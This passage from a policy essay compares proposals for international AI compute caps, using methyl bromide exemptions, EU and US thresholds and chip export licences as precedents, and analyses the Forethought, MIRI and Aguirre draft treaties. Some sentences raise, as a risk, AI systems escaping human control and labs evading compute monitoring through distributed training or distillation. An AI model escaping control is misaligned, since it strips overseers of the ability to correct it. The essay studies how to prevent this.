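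The exemptions then shrank almost every year. The figures below cover all countries and come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's expert panel, TEAP.

| For use in | Requested (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | about 16,050 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
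| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The increase in 2015 came when the ban reached developing countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the only exemption requested for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, and the parties granted it. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* says no government asked for an exemption in 2026.

Between 2005 and 2018 the parties granted at least 80% of the total requested every year, so most of the decline came from governments asking for less. The procedure probably encouraged smaller requests. Each exemption covered a named crop, a fixed amount and a single year. To renew it, a government had to make its case again to a panel of specialists, who could recommend a smaller amount if they thought growers had an alternative. The parties had also agreed that later requests should avoid increasing consumption except in unforeseen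 circumstances.

The decline may overstate how many growers gave up the gas. Some had stocks from before the ban, and TEAP cautions that growers may also have requested less because they were using these up. It suspects that substantial unreported stocks remain, perhaps 1,000 tonnes. Even so, TEAP reports that countries have phased out 62,000 tonnes worldwide over 30 years.

 

Another exemption in the same treaty has persisted. Countries may use unlimited methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine or just before shipment, with no expiry date. Producers made 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, more than half of what the parties granted for critical uses in 2005. TEAP says that virtually all the pre-shipment uses, about 3,000 tonnes, have effective alternatives. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling. The contrast between the two exemptions suggests that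 an exemption is much more likely to disappear if it has a limit, an end date and an outside reviewer.

An AI regime could copy that procedure, but technology would do less to reduce the demand for exemptions. A tomato grower wants the same crop each year, so once a substitute for the gas works, the grower no longer needs an exemption. Some scientific projects are similar. If a project needs 3 × 10^27 FLOP under a cap of 10^27, and efficiency triples each year, it will fit under the cap a year later. But if the regime cuts the cap by two thirds each year to maintain an absolute ceiling on capability, the project will always need three times the legal amount. Most AI labs also want a better model than last year's, so their demand for compute would not fade as the growers' demand for the gas did. And a model trained under a one-year exemption remains in use after the exemption ends, whereas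 the pesticide is used up.

### AI thresholds and chip licences

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties but may still train and sell the model, so the threshold triggers oversight but is not a cap. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the threshold without new legislation. *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the provision, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware among the possible reasons, but does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

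The pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. In January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update it before the rules took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some support for a revision was not commercial, and came from experts including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. They also wanted a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

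The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of the law as of 27 July 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. If the threshold is meant to single out the few most advanced models, it no longer does so, but it still catches models that may be dangerous.

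Companies did get relief elsewhere in the Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that supporters presented as simplification and a defence of Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

American thresholds have been less durable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also included a threshold, but the governor vetoed it. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) note that the bill's final draft had no way to update the definition of a covered model except to adjust it for inflation. They recommend regular reviews by a competent body, with a clause in the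 law to limit that body's authority.

Weil and colleagues also suggest that exempting particular groups, such as small businesses, often resolves a dispute better than changing the threshold for everyone. Exemptions are sensible for reporting duties, where the regulator loses some information. They would be riskier under an absolute ceiling, because one exempt lab could build the forbidden model.

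American chip controls show how quickly licences can replace a general rule. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said that vetted buyers in China could buy the much faster H200 if the government received 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case.

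The H20 chip did not change between April and July, so technical change cannot explain the reversal. Commercial pressure and trade negotiations are more likely reasons. The payments also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. A treaty could avoid this by forbidding members to charge for exemptions. The controls still limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, but licensing a faster chip weakens them directly.

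### Why progress works against an AI cap

As computers improved, the old export limits applied to more and more ordinary machines. If officials had done nothing, exporters would eventually have needed a licence for a desktop. The industry had to persuade the government to relax the limits, and technical progress was its best argument.

An unchanged AI cap, by contrast, gets looser every year as algorithms improve. To hold effective compute at a fixed ceiling, the regulator has to keep lowering the cap, so opponents would win outright just by delaying the next cut, with the kind of postponement that Raposo describes in the EU. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a two-year delay would leave capped labs with nine times the effective compute that the ceiling allows.

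Methyl bromide regulators did not have this problem, because a tonne of the gas does the same damage whenever someone releases it. They could set the legal amount at zero and then consider exceptions, so the ban stayed in place if they failed to agree on one. An AI treaty could gain part of this advantage with a cap that falls automatically unless members vote to suspend the cut. But its drafters would have to choose the rate of decline in advance, which would be difficult because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

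Delay is less of a threat to the top lab's relative lead. If both tiers benefit equally from new methods, an unchanged cap preserves that lead, and lobbyists would have to win an increase to shrink it. The history of the computer limit suggests they might, since it rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years by GAO's count, or about 2.4-fold a year. If an AI cap rose at the same rate while the top lab's training compute stayed constant, a tenfold compute lead would disappear in about 2.7 years. If efficiency also tripled each year, the capped labs' effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year.

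Capped labs could also borrow the computer industry's argument. As chips get cheaper, more universities and small companies will be able to afford training runs that reach the cap, and a limit that once affected a few large companies will start to look like a nuisance for everyone. Falling costs and better algorithms would then give lobbyists a reason to call the cap outdated and regulators a reason to lower it. The European dispute already shows this conflict. A threshold that many models exceed seems too low for identifying frontier models, but it may be too high for guarding against a fixed level of danger.

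Each cut to the cap would also take away a lab's right to repeat a training run it had lawfully completed the year before, whereas computer makers wanted permission to sell new products. The lab might have built a data centre for runs of that size. Its government would have to justify the loss to voters by pointing to a danger they might never have seen, because the treaty was meant to prevent it.

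## How draft agreements would keep the tiers apart

Treaty drafters can prepare for that pressure in three ways. They can give the international lab so much compute that capped labs need years to catch up, restrict chips and research as well as training runs, or set up a body that keeps revising the cap. Each strategy has published proposals, but only the one from Forethought, a research organisation, includes a lab exempt from the cap from the start. The others would cap every lab, so adding an exemption would change how they work.

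### A growing lead

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium of states that ran the first international communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy in later, and so could large companies. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out.

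Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 FLOP, and overseers would check that such a model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A country outside the project could remain "in good standing" by respecting the same limit and not attacking members. In return, it would get a share of the profits and cheap, restricted API access to the project's models. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

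The main objection is that the plan keeps the international lab ahead by speeding up the most dangerous work. Forethought accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worth it for "the ability to stop and start". A developer with close rivals risks being overtaken if it pauses, and Forethought thinks that pausing for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors.

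For a rough estimate of this trade, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the top lab's training compute would have grown fourfold a year anyway, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. A run ten times larger then brings each capability forward by about 11 months. The capped labs reach that capability on the same date as before, provided the extra compute does not also speed up the discovery of methods that spread to them. The top lab therefore has such a system to itself for about 11 months longer. If it pauses for those months, its next system arrives no sooner than it would have, and researchers get longer to study the current one. If it keeps going, because members want a return on their money or fear a country outside the treaty, the larger run only makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

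Lowering the cap tenfold would raise the compute ratio as much as a tenfold larger run at the top lab would, but without speeding up that lab. It would also delay the capped labs by 2.1 years, which a larger run would not. However, a lower cap would burden the members' own companies, whereas larger runs would mainly use public money. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost close to a tenth of the world's annual output. Governments could probably keep making runs larger for only a few years.

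The international project's larger training runs would not slow the capped labs' progress on algorithms. The project could lower the compute threshold as methods improve, and an absolute ceiling on the labs' capabilities would hold only if it did. Distillation is harder to prevent, because countries that stay below the limit are rewarded with access to the project's models, and their labs could train on the outputs. If the project withdrew that access to protect its lead, it would lose one of its main ways to enforce the limit. It could reduce this conflict by selling access only to older models.

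Forethought relies on very strong information security, and would encrypt the model weights and split the decryption key among the founders. That protects the weights from theft, but it doesn't stop staff from leaving with knowledge of the project's methods. The draft treaty has no rule about where they may work next, and a contractor that also sells its own products would employ people with the same knowledge. The treaty handles companies better, because those that buy shares profit when the project succeeds and so have less reason to lobby for a higher cap.

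### Hard limits on chips and training

MIRI's draft agreement would halt the most advanced work everywhere. The full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and the training data. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

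Within 120 days, every state would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory and approve each transfer. The governing council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no state could stockpile chips to use after leaving the agreement.

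Inspectors would struggle to enforce the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

### Why MIRI does not rely on a compute cap alone

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, several of which get around a cap on training. A model can become more capable after training if its owner lets it work longer on a problem, and that work does not count toward the cap. A developer may also need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a leading model but only a few to run it.

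Distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places work on one model, could keep each site below the size that inspectors monitor. Regulators could respond by lowering the permitted size or restricting memory, but they would then be inspecting more ordinary computing. Smuggled chips are hard to trace because they leave few sales records. Even if inspectors can see 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% may be enough chips for a dangerous training run.

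Better algorithms weaken these limits. Sixteen H100s now need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, then three years from now the same chips could get the same result in about a month. A well-funded university could then match today's 10^24-FLOP models on a cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, in a run far below the size it bans.

Barnett judges that governments could reverse some of these failures, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or the political influence of AI companies, but could almost never reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model. This is a reason to act before a method spreads, and it leads MIRI to propose restricting research as well as hardware.

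### Limits on research and their cost

The draft restricts work on training methods that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers distributed training and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. States could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery, robotics for specific tasks and similar applications would remain unrestricted.

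Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it partly because AI efficiency triples each year, which would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. A sudden discovery could also leave regulators no time to respond. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. And a different approach to AI might need so few chips that hardware controls would miss it.

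To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The small number of people involved makes this more practical. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. But they concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed. In an earlier study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett also found that the experiments behind many past innovations used little compute.

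The restrictions would affect far more than those few hundred people. A student might be unable to study the subject, and a professor could break the law by publishing a more efficient training method, even one meant to save electricity. Researchers would find it hard to know in advance which work was forbidden, because nobody can be sure which methods will "significantly increase" capability until someone tries them at scale. The technical body could also change the rules later. Scientists who had worked in a newly forbidden field would remain under observation after changing jobs.

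Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech, so the law remains unsettled. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI research, since the same mathematics has many harmless uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and the centralised control of chips. They suggest narrow powers and multilateral checks, and argue that a few people controlling superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

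A gentler approach would be for governments to pay AI researchers to work on safety or medicine. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre similarly paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. This would reduce researchers' temptation to move to a country outside the treaty, though it would not restore their freedom to choose a subject.

### Adding a top lab to the MIRI draft

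Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt. Others include a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Under their draft, the technical body could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities such as medical technology if its director-general considers them safe. A top lab would need a much broader exemption, because it would be doing the general-purpose research that the agreement is meant to stop.

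With such an exemption, the research ban would keep the top lab's methods out of other labs. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. A capped lab that hired one of the top lab's scientists could not legally use an unlisted method in a run above that size, and inspectors reading the code might notice if it tried. The list would restrict the use of the scientist's knowledge for as long as the treaty lasts, while a non-compete clause would only delay the scientist's next job. But the top lab would become the only legal employer for much of the field, and over time fewer outsiders would have the skill to check its safety claims.

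Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, would become a new problem if a top lab sold access to models much stronger than those that already exist. Capped labs could copy these models with very little compute. For instance, training a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's examples takes less than a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins. A capped lab could train an older model this way without asking an inspector. Either the treaty would have to forbid training on the top lab's outputs and examine much smaller training runs, or the top lab would have to stop outsiders from using its models.

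The top lab's weights would be even more dangerous if its models could cause a catastrophe. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. A stolen model of that size would fit on the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, which is 16 H100s with 1.28 terabytes of memory. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Once the top lab built a dangerous model, the members would have to monitor what people ran on their chips as well as what they trained. The draft is meant to avoid this by stopping development before such a model exists.

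### Repeated revision

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets the limit much higher and would allow it to change. Its appendixes suggest limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. The second is the speed of about 100,000 H100s at their full rating. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee both limits. The agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if, for example, developers could prove that their systems were safe. Aguirre exempts no one because he thinks no institution could control superintelligence.

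Much of the enforcement would rely on chips. Each chip would have security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone, and would stop after a certain amount of computation unless it received new permission. In a two-tier regime, the members could use the same system to limit the top lab, allowing it to enlarge its runs only in steps they had approved.

Under the other proposals, a capped lab could legally train an AI researcher and then run it on as many chips as it could buy. Aguirre's limit on running models would restrict how fast a large group of cooperating copies could work. The limit applies to each connected system, so a lab could still run separate ones.

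His accounting rules also cover distillation, by counting the compute used to train the teacher model as part of the student's. If the top lab trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, any student of that model, however small, would break a cap of 10^27. This is the clearest legal rule on distillation in the three proposals. Violations would still be difficult to prove, since AI-written text spreads across the internet and a lab may not know where its data came from. The rules also exclude trial models that a developer trains and discards, so capped labs could still experiment with better methods.

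Aguirre concedes that those methods could defeat the plan. He cites a study that found the compute needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would become ten times weaker in two and a half years. He also expects objections about privacy and accepts that such control over chips would look a lot like nationalising computation.

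Lowering the cap helps only if the agency does it before capped labs pass the ceiling. After that, the labs still have the models they trained, and no one can verify that they have deleted them. A lab can also improve an old model by training it further with new methods, so a regime that relies on revising the cap would need something like MIRI's separate limit on further training.

### Who could block a reduction

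Under Forethought's plan, the United States could raise or lower the compute threshold alone, or block any change to it. It would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds, but Forethought's list of these includes deploying a model and amending the treaty, not changing the threshold. Companies that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade only the US government, which repeatedly loosened its limits on computer and chip exports.

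The United States might also be able to reach the two-thirds vote needed for major decisions on its own. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23% and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, slightly more than two thirds. Forethought's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty omits that condition. A real treaty would need to keep the condition and should add the threshold to the list.

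In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a permanent reduction in a threshold. The director-general of the technical body may lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council at first consists of those two countries, each with a veto, and any state admitted later would also have one. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the rules, but it would also make a cap that has become too loose harder to tighten.

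But the draft also gives the two governments a way around a deadlock. Either country's inspectors may refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP, so a government that failed to get the cap lowered could, in practice, impose a lower one on the other country by refusing to approve larger runs. This would make a reduction much harder to block, but it could also start retaliation in which neither side approved anything. If the top lab's runs needed the same two approvals, the dispute would affect them too.

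Under Aguirre's proposal, the agency would agree on limits with the states that sign, but he gives no voting rule. If every state has to consent, the state whose labs would lose most can block a cut. A cap that falls automatically would help under any voting rule.

### Fixed terms and withdrawal

A state that cannot change the cap may try to end the agreement or leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the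 agreement for two years or end it.

This procedure is designed to loosen a limit, but keeping capability under an absolute ceiling requires tightening it. Deadlock is also dangerous under Finke's draft, because a state that wanted no cap could refuse both the conditions and the extension, then wait for the agreement to lapse. MIRI's draft has no end date, so the cap stays unchanged when the parties disagree. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last year preparing for larger runs.

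Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. An example is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to rival the leaders and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

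Four months' notice would be too short for a two-tier regime that limits only single training runs. A capped state could legally collect chips for research and for serving customers, give notice, and begin a run far above the cap on the day it left. With a compute ratio of 10, it might only need to combine data centres it already had. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters or disable them. Afterwards, other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from developing superintelligence. These terms would make leaving much less attractive, but they might also deter states from joining. Even harsh terms would not guarantee that states stay, since North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences.

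### The three strategies compared

The table shows how each strategy addresses the four forces that could close the gap. It includes plans that lack a top lab as if the regime had added one.

| Force | Growing lead | Hard limits | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Top lab stays ahead while its runs grow, but capped labs keep improving | Research limits slow progress, though small projects may escape notice | Works only if cuts keep pace with progress |
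| Distillation | Selling access helps outsiders copy | Copying can take place below the monitoring threshold | A student inherits its teacher's compute, but proof is difficult |
| Staff movement | Strong security, but no rule on later jobs | Recruits' methods are illegal in large runs | Lower caps can offset leaks after the fact |
| Lobbying | One government decides | Two governments must agree to loosen the cap | States can win by delaying a cut |

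A growing lead suits a regime whose main goal is to keep the top lab ahead. It requires the least intrusion into other labs and rewards those that cooperate. But it can't keep capped labs below a fixed level of danger, and it depends on the top lab using its lead to slow down.

Hard limits are the most promising way to hold an absolute ceiling, because they act on the source of the problem. They also require the most from governments and scientists, and are the hardest to reconcile with a top lab, which would produce the very discoveries and models that the rest of the treaty tries to prevent. Revision is necessary either way, since no one knows how fast algorithms will improve. But revision alone is a weak safeguard, because a lapse in attention or a single veto can let capped labs pass the ceiling permanently.

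The strategies can support one another. Limits on research would slow algorithmic progress, so the cap would need smaller and less frequent cuts. Aguirre's accounting rule would close the gap in MIRI's draft that lets small distillation runs escape the limit. Forethought's profit shares could compensate states for a lower cap. The least sensible combination is a rapidly growing top lab and a cap that nobody lowers, because the top lab would produce new methods and strong teacher models that other labs would be free to use.

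### Can a cap be both safe and acceptable?

The cap is hard to set in any treaty that exempts one lab. If it is so low that runs just above it are clearly harmless, governments will want to exceed it for their own medical or military projects. A cap they would accept may be so high that no one knows whether runs above it are safe, and a run that is unsafe at a national lab may be just as unsafe at an international one.

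The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse or racing, who holds the model matters a great deal, and one well-guarded lab is safer than thirty. But if the danger is that a system will escape human control, it makes little difference whether the lab is national or international. The international lab's one advantage in that case is that, without competitors, it can enlarge its models in small steps and test each one before going further.

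Developers have already trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP, and the largest known run used about 500 times that amount. A top lab could therefore work well above MIRI's cap, with existing methods, without exceeding the size of runs that the world has already survived. Its models could still be more capable than the earlier ones, because newer methods get more from the same compute. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, every run that needed the exemption would be larger than any known run to date. The lower cap therefore makes the exemption safer, although countries would more readily sign a treaty with the higher one.

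MIRI calls its threshold a "gamble" that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement, and it accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value. Its draft would reduce resistance to the cap by letting people keep today's models and allowing exceptions for particular uses. A hospital, for example, could keep using the best existing system and might get permission for a large medical model. National champions and defence ministries, the groups most likely to fight the cap, would gain much less from these concessions.

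The treaty could partly solve this problem by capping everyone at first and exempting an international lab only after researchers had shown that they could control systems of the next size. That would answer the objection that an exemption merely moves the danger, but member states would be capped for years before they received anything from the lab. Finke also sees a risk in this sequence. If the limits could change only once a certain state had joined the project, that state could keep everyone else under the cap by staying out.
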